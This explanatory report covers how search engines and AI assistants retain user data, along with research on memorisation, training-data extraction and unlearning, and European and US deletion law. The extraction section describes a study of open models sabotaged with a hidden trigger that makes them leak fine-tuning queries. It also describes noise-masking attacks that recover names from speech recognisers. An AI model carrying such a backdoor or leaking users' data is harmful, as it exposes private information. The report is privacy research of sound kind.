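Suppose people make a certain query once every 60 days on average. A 90-day log contains it 90 / 60 = 1.5 times on average, and an 18-month log, which covers about 547 days, contains it about 9 times. If the searches arrive at random, the chance that the query is missing is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent, for the short log and about 0.01 percent for the long one.

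Nine searches are still a poor sample. If 40 percent of people prefer a particular result, the standard error of the share observed in n searches is √(0.4 × 0.6 / n), which is 16 percentage points when n is 9. A query made 1,000 times a day appears 90,000 times in the short log and 547,000 times in the long one. The longer log reduces its standard error from 0.16 points to 0.07, which could change hardly any ranking decisions. A query made once in ten years will probably be missing from both logs. The longer period therefore matters most for queries that are rare but recur.

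Having more users can make up for keeping data for a shorter time. A search engine with ten times as many users would collect the same nine examples in about 55 days.

### How the search engines changed their periods

Google kept search logs indefinitely until 2007, when it set a limit of 18 months. It cut this to nine months in September 2008, according to EDRi's *Google reduces search data retention time to 9 months, but not enough* (2008). The Working Party's opinion had found no basis for keeping personal data beyond six months and said that search engines did not need to identify users to improve their results. A company that wanted to keep data longer would have to prove that this was strictly necessary. The regulators also said that the cuts companies had already made suggested the earlier periods had been longer than necessary.

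Yahoo went furthest, announcing in December 2008 that it would cut its retention period from 13 months to 90 days, except in cases of fraud and data security. The Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo rolls out new data-retention policy* (2008) reported that Yahoo would remove parts of IP addresses, alter cookies and delete other details that might identify someone. Yahoo did not promise to delete the searches, and *Yahoo Adopts New Search Engine Retention Policy* lists data the company would still keep indefinitely, including time stamps, pages viewed and a persistent cookie identifier.

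Microsoft responded that it could not cut retention to zero. Its director of privacy strategy, Brendon Lynch, said that keeping no data would reduce the quality of Live Search, the predecessor of Bing, according to Boulton's article *Microsoft* (2008). He added that a company with more data to analyse could do more to improve its results. Microsoft had already concluded that six months was feasible, however, which weakens his argument as a defence of long retention. It wanted Google and Yahoo to accept the same limit so that no company would gain an advantage.

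In January 2010, Microsoft said it would delete the IP addresses attached to Bing searches after six months instead of 18, phasing in the change over the next 12 to 18 months. It would still keep identifiers that link a user's sessions, such as cookie codes, for the full 18 months.

In a letter to Google, the regulators in the Article 29 Working Party (2009) rejected the company's reasons for needing nine months and objected to its deleting only the last part of each IP address. The remaining part could belong to any of 254 addresses. The regulators wrote again in May 2010, criticising Google and Microsoft for keeping cookies for 18 months, which let the companies link searches long after they had deleted or shortened the IP addresses (Out-Law News, 2010).

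Yahoo had by then agreed to delete full IP addresses, but the Article 29 Working Party (2010) told it that partial deletion was not true anonymisation. Yahoo used hashing, which turns an identifier into a code. Unless the company mixes in random data, the same identifier always produces the same code, so one person's searches can remain linked. The Working Party said it could not conclude that any of the three companies complied with European law. It had no power to enforce that view itself, although its member authorities did.

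In April 2011, Yahoo dropped its 90-day limit and said it would keep raw search logs for 18 months. It wanted to offer more personalised services and move closer to the "competitive norm", according to Out-Law News' *Yahoo! expands search engine data retention period*. Yahoo had expected the 90-day limit to win users' trust, and the Working Party had predicted that shorter retention would be a competitive advantage. But Yahoo's share of American searches fell from 20 percent in late 2008 to 16 percent in March 2011, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Yahoo to keep records of users’ search engine queries* (2011). This doesn't prove that the limit harmed its results, because a company can lose users for many other reasons.

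### What Chiou and Tucker found

In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), the economists Chiou and Tucker used the changes at Yahoo and Bing as a natural experiment. They obtained traffic data from Experian Hitwise, which combined internet providers' logs with opt-in panels to cover 25 million people worldwide. For UK users, Hitwise listed the 20 sites that people most often visited straight after each search engine, with each site's weekly share of the outgoing traffic.

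Chiou and Tucker identified the search sites on these lists. They reasoned that someone who goes from Bing to another search page, on Bing or elsewhere, has probably not found what they wanted, so more traffic of this kind would be a sign of worse results. The average search site on the lists received 0.85 percent of a search engine's outgoing clicks.

They then compared the search engine that changed its policy with the others:

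effect = (Bing after − Bing before) − (others after − others before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the search engines equally, such as a busy news week. Their regression does this with a separate allowance for each search engine, each destination site and each week:

share of visits = β₀ + β₁ × (Bing, after the change) + engine + site + week + error

The coefficient β₁ is the estimated effect in percentage points. A positive number would mean that people repeated more searches after a cut in retention. The table gives the estimates for three lengths of time around each announcement, with standard errors in brackets.

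| Change | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, 18 to 6 months (January 2010) | −0.052 (0.041) | −0.037 (0.098) | −0.046 (0.140) |
| Yahoo, 13 to 3 months (December 2008) | −0.015 (0.122) | −0.123 (0.195) | −0.173 (0.229) |
| Yahoo, 3 to 18 months (April 2011) | +0.013 (0.121) | +0.065 (0.110) | +0.069 (0.104) |

None of the nine estimates differs significantly from zero. If anything, they are evidence against the idea that old data helps, since repeat searches fell slightly after the cuts and rose slightly after Yahoo returned to 18 months. But the three columns overlap, so the estimates are not nine separate tests.

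The estimate for Bing is much more precise than the one for Yahoo. Over two months, the 95 percent interval for Bing (about two standard errors either way) runs from −0.13 to +0.03 points, which rules out an increase of more than about 3 percent of an average search site's traffic. For Yahoo's cut over the same length of time, the interval runs from −0.25 to +0.22, which leaves room for an increase of about a quarter of that traffic. Chiou and Tucker call the likely effects small, which is more convincing for Bing than for Yahoo.

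More importantly, the companies had changed very little when Chiou and Tucker took their measurements. Microsoft did not expect to finish removing IP addresses until 2011 at the earliest, but the longest comparison ended around July 2010. Yahoo began its cut in January 2009 but did not expect to complete it across all its services until mid-2010. Its return to 18 months was due to start in mid-to-late July 2011 (Kaye, 2011, *Yahoo Flips Decision on Data Retention Time*). By October, six months after the announcement, Yahoo could have built up at most about six months of raw logs.

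Even if fully carried out, the change would have removed identifiers and left most queries and clicks in place. The results suggest that search engines can promise to remove identifiers sooner without an obvious loss of quality, which supports the regulators' argument. These results are weak evidence about how deleting the searches themselves would affect quality.

Chiou and Tucker use Google only for comparison and say that it did not change its policy. But three months before Yahoo's announcement, Google had cut the time it kept IP addresses to nine months, so the two longer comparisons include that change. The effect was probably small, since Google kept its cookies for 18 months throughout.

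A null result for Bing and Yahoo may apply to Google for common queries but not for rare ones. In March 2011 Google handled about 66 percent of American searches and Yahoo 16 percent, so Google collected as many searches in 90 days as Yahoo did in about a year. For common queries, a shorter period should therefore hurt Google even less than Yahoo. For rare queries, it could hurt Google more, because Google would lose useful evidence that Yahoo barely had. If Google receives a query once every 60 days, Yahoo would receive it about once every eight months. Cutting the log from 18 months to 90 days would reduce Google's examples of that query from nine to 1.5, and Yahoo's from about two to 0.4.

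Total traffic to search sites could easily fail to show that answers to unusual questions had become worse, because people who get a poor answer may give up instead of searching again. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may miss subtle changes in quality and that old logs may have other uses, such as testing new algorithms and preventing fraud.

### What happens when a search engine really has less data

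In *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2023) ran a controlled experiment instead of relying on a natural one. Cliqz, a small German search engine, agreed to vary its click data while leaving its software unchanged.

Cliqz took the queries its users made on any search engine during one week of April 2020 and sorted them into five groups by frequency. The researchers drew 1,000 queries at random from each group. For each query, Cliqz had counts of how often people had clicked on each web address. It reran the searches at twelve data levels, from 100 percent down to 0.1 percent, by multiplying the counts by a fraction and rounding down. Two research assistants and 563 online workers then rated the top five results for 493 of the queries, at five of the data levels, on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters did not know which search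 engine or data level the results came from. An empty results page counted as 1.

The table shows how far the ratings fell with less data, calculated from differences between the study's regression estimates.

| Queries | Searches per week, each | Share of traffic | With 50% of data | With 20% | With 10% | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.61 |
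| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.97 |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.66 | −3.14 |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | −0.13 | −0.35 | −0.73 | −2.78 |
| Rarest 75% | 1.0 | 56% | −0.31 | −0.52 | −0.93 | −2.79 |

Cliqz could lose nine-tenths of its data without visible harm to results for the most popular queries. For the rarest queries, losing half was already noticeable, and the ratings kept rising with more data, up to all that Cliqz had. The share of rated queries that returned no results grew from 3 percent with the full data to 13 percent with a tenth of it and 51 percent with a hundredth.

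Rare queries matter because the two rarest groups made up 74 percent of the traffic in the sample. Weighted by traffic, cutting the data to a fifth lowers the average rating by about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, and cutting it to half lowers it by about 0.2. A search engine that deleted everything older than 90 days from an 18-month log would keep about a sixth of its data. For a small search engine, the drop in quality would be modest on average and concentrated on rare queries.

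Keeping data for a shorter time probably harms the service somewhat less than the experiment suggests, for two reasons. Cliqz rounded click counts down, so an address with a single click vanished whenever less than 100 percent of the data was kept, whereas about half of such clicks would survive if a company halved its retention period. Cliqz also did not retrain its software to work with less data. The experiment does not show how much data Google would need, because a query that Cliqz saw once a week might reach Google hundreds of times.

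Klein and colleagues also compared Cliqz with its larger rivals, Google and Bing. Its results were about as good for popular queries and clearly worse for rare ones. They attribute the gap to Google's larger supply of click data. That explanation fits the experiment, but the comparison alone can't rule out other advantages, such as a larger index of web pages.

Studies of search engines in ordinary use support the experiment's result. According to Klein and colleagues, He and colleagues (2017) studied several hundred billion searches on two large search engines. The more often people had made a query before, the more often they clicked the top result, but each additional search added less. Schaefer and Sapi (2020) found a similar pattern at Yahoo, and found that the search engine learned faster when it could follow individual users. Cutting the link between a person's searches may therefore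 slow this learning even if the company keeps every query. Both studies observed existing differences instead of creating them, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiment.

### News goes stale, but names and accents don't

Cliqz removed old and new clicks in the same proportion. A retention limit removes only old clicks, whose value depends on the subject of the search. In April 2020, rumours that Kim Jong-un had died sent people searching for his name. Clicks from the previous year would have pointed to his biography, while clicks from that morning would have pointed to the news. A search engine that gave them all equal weight would have served those users badly.

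One can make this more precise by supposing that the value of a click halves every h days. The share of the total possible value that a log of T days contains is then:

1 − 2^(−T/h)

If data loses half its value every 30 days (h = 30 days), a 90-day log holds 87.5 percent of the value of a log kept indefinitely, and an 18-month log holds nearly all of it. If h is five years, the 90-day log holds about 3 percent and the 18-month log about 19 percent, so the longer log is worth more than five times as much. For news, h is around 30 days or much less, while for the pronunciation of a surname it is closer to five years.

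Chiou and Tucker suggest that demand for current news may explain why they found no effect. They also cite a 2008 Google figure that 20 percent of each day's searches had not occurred in the previous 90 days. Some of these searches would have been about new events, where old logs could not help, and others would have been rare or seasonal. A 90-day log in December contains nothing from the previous Christmas, but a company could keep last year's totals for seasonal queries and delete the individual searches.

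Old data is more useful for speech recognition than for search. A recording of a strong regional accent is still a good example two years later. If a company stores 100,000 recordings a day from volunteers, it would collect about nine examples of a surname that occurs in one recording in a million in 90 days, and would need 500 days to collect fifty. The company could ask people to read the name aloud, or keep only the recordings with unusual words or voices for longer. The drawback of the second option is that the people who are easiest to identify would have their recordings stored longest.

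A recording is also more valuable once a person has transcribed it, because someone has already paid for the correct transcript. This may be why Apple and Google keep reviewed records for longer than the rest.

### What conversational assistants now offer

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 2025) introduced a longer retention period for some users of its conversational assistant, Claude. If people with personal accounts let Anthropic train on their chats, it could keep new and resumed chats for up to five years. Otherwise, its existing 30-day period would continue. Anthropic said the longer period would help it develop models and improve their safety. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new policy allowed training unless the user switched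 it off.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company erases a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it, but sets no fixed date for erasing saved chats that nobody deletes. Anthropic keeps the five-year copies in what it calls a de-identified format. As with AOL's logs, removing the account name from a long conversation about someone's job and family may not make it anonymous.

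ChatGPT works in a similar way. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that saved chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. The company then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security or legal obligations, or has already de-identified them and separated them from the account. Temporary chats do not appear in the user's history, and OpenAI does not train on them, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety.

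Google is the only one of the three that sets a default expiry date for saved chats, and Gemini users can change it from 18 months to three months, 36 months or no limit. However, Google is ending its 72-hour retention period for temporary chats and for people who had turned off "Keep activity". McNeal (2026) reported on 17 November 2026, in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training*, that Google would keep chats for around two months when a user's history is off, and that the change would reach all users in the following weeks. Сизов (2026) adds, in *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, that the longer period also covers temporary chats and that Google gave protecting its services and users as one reason.

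The same update lets people keep their chat history without allowing Google to train on it. Until now one setting controlled both, so anyone who wanted to look up an old conversation also had to make it available for training. People have more control over training, but Google now keeps the most private chats about 20 times as long.

| Assistant | Saved chats | After the user deletes a chat | Temporary chats | Main exceptions |
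|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | No fixed date; training copies for up to five years if the user allows training | Erased within 30 days | 30 days by default | Up to two years for chats flagged as breaking the rules; five years for feedback |
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes them | Erased within 30 days | Up to 30 days | Security and legal needs; chats already de-identified |
| Gemini | 18 months by default | Deletion starts at once | About two months under the new terms, previously 72 hours | Up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |

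The search engine studies are a poor guide to whether these retention periods are necessary, because an assistant learns from whole conversations and not just from counts of clicks. Old chats may teach a model which tasks people bring to it, but they also contain answers from weaker models. The field changes quickly, so a chat probably loses most of its value as a record of how people use an assistant well before five years have passed.

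Companies also no longer keep chats only to improve their models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, on every platform that offers those models, to check for misuse. The 30 days are a minimum as well as a maximum. Courts can also set a minimum. In 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI told its users that the order did not change which chats it could train on, but for a time users could not rely on the delete button to erase a conversation.

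## What is left after the data is deleted?

Someone tells a smart speaker, "Remind me to call Doctor Okafor about the biopsy on Thursday", then deletes the recording in the app that evening. The audio file disappears from the account, but by then the company may hold a transcript, a reviewer's copy, a backup, measurements taken from the voice and a model trained on the request. Deleting the audio does not necessarily remove any of these.

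### Following one recording

The speech software writes the transcript almost immediately, often to a separate log. The transcript contains everything sensitive about the request except the voice. If the company chose the clip for human review, the company also has a copy of it with a corrected transcript. Companies usually detach such copies from the user's account to protect the speaker, so the delete button may no longer remove them.

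Companies back up whole databases so that they can recover from a failure. Removing one record from a backup takes a lot of work, so companies commonly leave it there until the whole backup expires. If they restore the backup before then, the deleted record comes back unless they have kept a list of deletions to reapply.

Derived features are numbers that software calculates from the recording, such as Alexa's voice profiles. Nobody can simply play a voice profile back, but a company can use it to recognise the same speaker elsewhere, so it is still identifiable data.

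If a company trained a speech model on a recording of someone mentioning a Thursday biopsy and their doctor's name, deleting the recording does not undo its effect on the model. Training slightly changed many of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, and engineers cannot identify which ones hold information about the biopsy. Usually the model has only become a little better at recognizing the word "Thursday", but occasionally someone can extract the doctor's name from it.

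### How researchers test for memorisation

A model has memorised an example if it can reproduce details that it could not have worked out from the rest of its training data. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives a definition based on a comparison:

memorisation of x = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

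Measuring this directly requires training many models. Researchers can use less computation by giving a language model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it continues with the original words. This test, called extraction, is easy to get wrong. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that a chatbot will repeat almost any text when told to, including text it has never seen. Researchers therefore have to show that the model produces its training text more readily than comparable new text.

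Speech recognisers pose a similar problem, because a good one transcribes most recordings correctly whether or not it trained on them. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, solved this by planting examples that no recogniser could learn from ordinary speech. They had a synthetic voice read seven random words at four times the normal speed, and put each recording into the training set between one and 16 times. After training, they ranked the model's accuracy on each planted recording against 20,000 similar recordings that it had never heard. The score is called exposure:

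exposure = log₂(number of unseen recordings) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

A planted recording that ranks in the middle has an exposure of 1, which is no sign of memorisation. One that ranks first has an exposure of log₂ 20,000, or about 14.3. In a model with 600 million parameters, recordings planted 16 times almost always reached this maximum. Models can also show signs of memorising a recording planted only once. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports an average exposure of 4.8 for such recordings in a later test on a model of the same size, equivalent to ranking in the top 4 percent.

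Earlier studies summarised in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) found that a model is more likely to reproduce training data when the data is repeated, the model is larger or the prompt is longer. Liu, Zhang and Peng note in *Mitigating Unintended Memorization in Language Models via Alternating Teaching* (2022) that language models also tend to memorise rare or unique sequences. A model can predict "call the doctor on Thursday" from thousands of similar requests, but it can only get a surname like "Okafor" right by storing it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, among related languages, models memorise more from those with less training data. The people whose data a service most needs, such as speakers of these languages, are therefore probably also the most likely to have it memorised.

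### Getting names out of a speech recogniser

Planted recordings are artificial, and a high exposure does not mean that an outsider could recover anything. In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2022), Amid, Thakkar and colleagues at Google tried to recover real names instead. They trained a recogniser on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks. They then took some 9,600 training sentences in which a name followed the word "mister", replaced the name with silence or noise such as music or café chatter, and played the result to the model. The model often produced a name where it should have left a gap.

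The researchers repeated the test with a synthetic voice reading the same sentences, and with 111 sentences that were not in the training data. The table shows how often the model wrote the correct name and how often it wrote any name from its training data.

| What the researchers played | Correct name, silence | Any name, silence | Correct name, other noises | Any name, other noises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
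| Training recordings | 11.8% | 55.2% | 7.9% | 52.2% |
| Training sentences, synthetic voice | 1.6% | 32.0% | 2.7% | 46.8% |
| New recordings | 0.9% | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.4% |
| New sentences, synthetic voice | 1.9% | 35.8% | 2.5% | 47.7% |

The model wrote some name almost as often for new recordings as for training recordings, so the "any name" figures mainly show that it had learned what usually follows "mister". The evidence of memorisation is in the first column, which shows that the model got the name right in 11.8 percent of the training recordings (about 1,100) but in only one of the 111 new ones.

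An attacker would find it hard to repeat that result because it required the original recording with only the name missing. With a synthetic voice, the rate was barely higher than for new sentences. The length of the silence also helped the model, and when the researchers used a fixed length, the rate fell to about 6 percent. Characters' names also recur throughout a novel, whereas a user may mention a doctor once. But the attack needed no access to the model's inner workings, so anyone who could send audio to the service could try it.

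A speech model can reveal names from its training recordings even if the transcripts are deleted before training. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) attacked a model first trained on audio without transcripts. They then taught it to transcribe using other recordings, after removing sentences with names following titles such as "mister". They still recovered the exact name from about 1.5 percent of the roughly 1,000 training recordings they tried, and from none of the 80 or so recordings the model had not been trained on. When they discarded answers that looked unreliable, up to 8.5 percent of the remaining attacks succeeded.

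An attacker may also want to find out whether a certain person's speech was in the training data, which could be revealing if all the speakers were patients at one clinic. Researchers at Amazon tested this in *Evaluating the vulnerability of end to end automation speech recognition models*. Against a model trained with strong measures to stop it fitting individual examples too closely, their attack was right 52 percent of the time overall, barely better than chance. But for about a quarter of the speakers, its precision exceeded 75 percent.

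### Models trained on conversations

Most research on extracting text from language models has used web pages and books, but some recent work concerns what users type. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* studies chatbots that handle jobs such as bookings. Because these chatbots give short, structured answers, extracting a training conversation word for word is harder than with a model that writes freely.

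How much of a user's words a model can reveal depends largely on which half of the conversation it learns to produce. Developers often train an assistant to predict only the answers, which gives it less training in reproducing the user's words. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) describes a test of the riskier method, training the model to produce both halves. The attacker supplies a known answer and asks the model to fill in the private question that led to it. Diffusion language models are well suited to this because they fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right.

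The clearest numbers come from an attack that requires sabotage. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a developer releases an open model with a hidden trigger and another company trains it further on private data. By sending the trigger to the finished model, the developer could recover up to 76.3 percent of 5,000 training queries word for word in realistic conditions. A model that had not been sabotaged would leak far less, but the result shows how much of users' wording a model can store in principle.

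### Removing an example from a model

The only certain way to remove a recording's influence is to train the model again without it, which takes too much computing to do for every deletion request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a faster method. The company splits its data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. When someone deletes a recording, the company retrains only the model that used it. This was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a set of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on a harder image task. Small models trained on less data can also be less accurate.

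Retraining also conflicts with short retention periods, because a company has to keep everyone else's recordings to train again without one person's. A company that deletes its training data after 90 days can't do this, but it can regularly retire its models and train new ones from scratch on the data it still holds. If it starts the new model from the old one, traces of the deleted data may survive, as the names did in the experiment by Jagielski and colleagues.

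Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model, instead of retraining it, until it performs badly on the deleted example. The adjusted model often passes a simple test, such as not reproducing the text when asked for it, but fails a harder one. Shi, Lee, Huang and colleagues tested eight methods in *MUSE* (2024). Most reduced word-for-word copying, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data. Unusually poor performance on a passage can reveal that someone tried to erase it.

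Deleted text can also return. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of storing a model's parameters less precisely, which companies routinely do to save memory. For unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the share of supposedly forgotten knowledge that remained rose from 21 percent to 83 percent. Further training can have a similar effect on text that a model merely avoids repeating. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes using the training service that OpenAI offers the public to get ChatGPT to produce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. Approximate unlearning may help stop accidental disclosures, but it is poor evidence that the data has gone.

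It is easier to stop the model from memorising the recording in the first place. One option is to remove sensitive words before training. When Amid and colleagues silenced the names after titles, the attack never recovered a correct name, and the recogniser's word error rate rose by only 0.1 points. But someone has to know in advance which words are sensitive, and a filter for names would miss "biopsy". Amid and colleagues also tried a more general defence, adding background noise and silencing a random word in each recording. This almost stopped the attack when it replaced the name with silence, but when it used other noises, the share of correct names fell only from 7.9 to 5.9 percent.

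Another option is to limit how much each example can change the model. In training, every example produces a gradient, a list of proposed changes to the parameters. Clipping shrinks any gradient g whose overall size exceeds a limit C:

clipped g = g × min(1, C / size of g)

Ordinary examples mostly fit what the model already does, so their gradients tend to be small. An unusual example produces a large gradient, and clipping removes most of its influence. Wang and colleagues found that clipping each example brought exposure down to about 1, even for recordings planted 16 times. It also roughly halved the speed of training and raised the word error rate of the 600-million-parameter model from 4.00 to 4.09 percent. For a model half that size, the error rate rose from 4.44 to 4.95 percent. Clipping the average gradient of four examples at a time avoided the slowdown and gave the larger model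 an error rate of 3.87 percent, slightly better than without clipping. However, it protected often-repeated recordings less well.

A limit on each recording is weaker than a limit on each person. Someone who contributes 500 recordings can still influence the model 500 times, and the same doctor's name may be in many of them. To limit each person's influence, the company would have to clip their combined contribution. Clipping also doesn't guarantee protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. To get that guarantee, the company has to add random noise to the clipped gradients, which makes the method a form of differential privacy and usually reduces accuracy.

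### What European law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also ask for their data to be erased, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims.

In *Digi* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice applied the storage rule to a forgotten copy of customer data. After a server fault, the Hungarian internet provider Digi had copied customers' data into a test database and left it there for about a year and a half, until an ethical hacker gained access to it. The court accepted that a company may copy data to run tests and correct faults if this is compatible with the reason it collected the data, but ruled that the company may not keep the copy once that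 work is finished. The same reasoning would allow an engineer to keep a failed Siri request while fixing the fault, but not indefinitely afterwards.

Since the storage rule covers only data that identifies people, a company could keep an anonymous model forever. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which succeeded the Article 29 Working Party, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. It is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting people's data from it, or of obtaining the data through ordinary queries, is insignificant. The test of reasonably likely means applies here too. National regulators decide case by case and can consider how the company limited the data it collected and how well the model resists attacks.

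A recogniser that returned a name from one in nine of its training recordings would probably struggle to meet this standard, although a surname alone does not always identify someone. In the Board's view, if a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it anonymous, the GDPR would no longer apply to the model's operation, so the earlier breach should not affect that operation. Because this gives companies a strong reason to show that their models are anonymous, regulators have reason to demand better evidence than a failed attempt to extract training data.

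The GDPR may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under the proposal, pseudonymous data would no longer have counted as personal data for a company that could not re-identify the people in it (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The member states rejected this and kept the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They announced their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations on a final text can't start until the European Parliament has a position too, and Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political groups were still far apart in October. The current GDPR applies in the meantime.

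The member states' text would also make it easier to train AI on personal data without consent. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that companies could use chats and posts from decades ago with almost no limits. The text mentions people's right to object, but noyb says this right already exists. The group is right that the change would weaken users' control over training. But a legal ground for training on old chats would not let companies store them forever, because the storage rule would still require a reason for keeping them.

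The Commission's proposal comes close to accepting that some sensitive data, such as health information, will stay in models. A company that found such data in a model would have to remove it. If that meant re-engineering the model, the company could instead prevent the data from appearing in outputs or reaching others, according to Pinsent Masons. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that little practical guidance exists on how to erase data from a trained model. The Commission's alternative is realistic given the performance of approximate unlearning, but it would leave Doctor Okafor's patient relying on an output filter.

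### American orders to delete

The 2023 Alexa case involved simpler leftovers, namely recordings and transcripts. Amazon had told parents that they could delete their children's recordings. The FTC alleged that Amazon ignored some of these requests and kept transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the audio. According to a summary of the allegations by the law firm Willkie (2023), Amazon also used transcripts to train Alexa without saying so in its privacy policy. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to a court order with a $25 million penalty, which the US Department of Justice announced. The order required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings and barred it from training on that data. The terms did not require Amazon to destroy models it had already trained.

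The FTC says in its guidance for businesses that companies deleting children's data must also remove it from backups and separate databases. It treats transcripts as data derived from a person's voice, so companies must delete them along with the audio.

In other cases the regulator has required companies to destroy models. It first did so in 2019, when it ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms that originated from data it had improperly taken from Facebook users (Mintz, 2024). In 2021 the regulator gave the photo app Everalbum 90 days to delete models it had developed with users' photos. Everalbum had allegedly kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, Everalbum also had to delete face embeddings. These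 numerical descriptions of users' faces are the visual equivalent of a voice profile.

Destroying a model removes the data from it and deprives the company of the benefit, so it deters more than a small fine does. But destroying a large assistant trained on many sources would cost an enormous amount, even if only a tiny share of the data were unlawful, and users would lose the service. This may be why the best-known orders have involved smaller companies.

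American regulators may now be less likely to order the deletion of data and algorithms. On 30 March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador described such remedies as "more extreme measures" but said all options remained available, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. That day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement carried no fine, but Clarifai deleted three million photos and the facial-recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* adds that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, about twelve years after it received the photos.

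### When a company has to keep the data

Companies have good reasons to keep some data after a user presses delete. If deletion took effect everywhere at once, an attacker could break into an account, misuse it and erase the evidence. Engineers may need to keep the record of a failed request for a few days to find the fault. Tax, consumer and other laws require certain records, and a company facing a lawsuit must not destroy evidence. These reasons justify keeping the data in a separate store with restricted access and a fixed expiry date, but not using it for training.

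A court can require a company to keep data that its users have deleted. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats to find out whether they contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order covered even temporary chats, as Willison noted with alarm in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. Most of the people whose deleted chats OpenAI had to keep had no part in the dispute.

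The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving outputs from accounts linked to websites that the news publishers had named. In October 2025 OpenAI said that it was holding the older chats in a locked store that only a small legal and security team could access, and that it had not handed them over.

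The order did not affect business customers whose contracts provided for zero data retention. OpenAI had never stored their prompts or answers, so it had nothing to preserve.

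## Can search queries be made anonymous by dropping the rare ones?

A company may want to share some of its search logs with researchers, or a regulator may order it to share them with competitors. One safeguard is to set a frequency threshold and release a query only if at least that many people have made it. AOL applied no threshold when it released search logs in 2006, so the files included searches that only one person had made.

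### What a threshold keeps and what it removes

The table shows an invented log of 1,000 searches and a threshold of 30 users. Nobody in it makes the same search twice.

| Query | Users | Released? |
|---|---|---|
| weather tomorrow | 600 | Yes |
| cheap flights to lisbon | 150 | Yes |
| how to descale a kettle | 50 | Yes |
| can tortoises eat courgette flowers | 12 | No |
| boiler leaking who pays tenant or landlord | 3 | No |
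| 185 other queries | 1 each | No |

The released queries account for 800 of the 1,000 searches, or 80 percent. But the log contains 190 distinct queries, and the threshold removes 187 of them, or 98 percent. In real logs, too, a few queries are hugely popular and most occur once or twice. People can therefore make a threshold look mild by counting searches or drastic by counting distinct queries.

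A threshold applies k-anonymity, the rule that at least k people must share every combination of identifying details in a data set. With k = 30, those details can't narrow a record down to fewer than 30 people. The protection depends on which details count as identifying. If the full text of the query counts, the company has to drop the question about tortoises, although it reveals almost nothing about who asked. If only location and device count, the company can keep that question, but it can also keep a query containing the name of the person who typed it.

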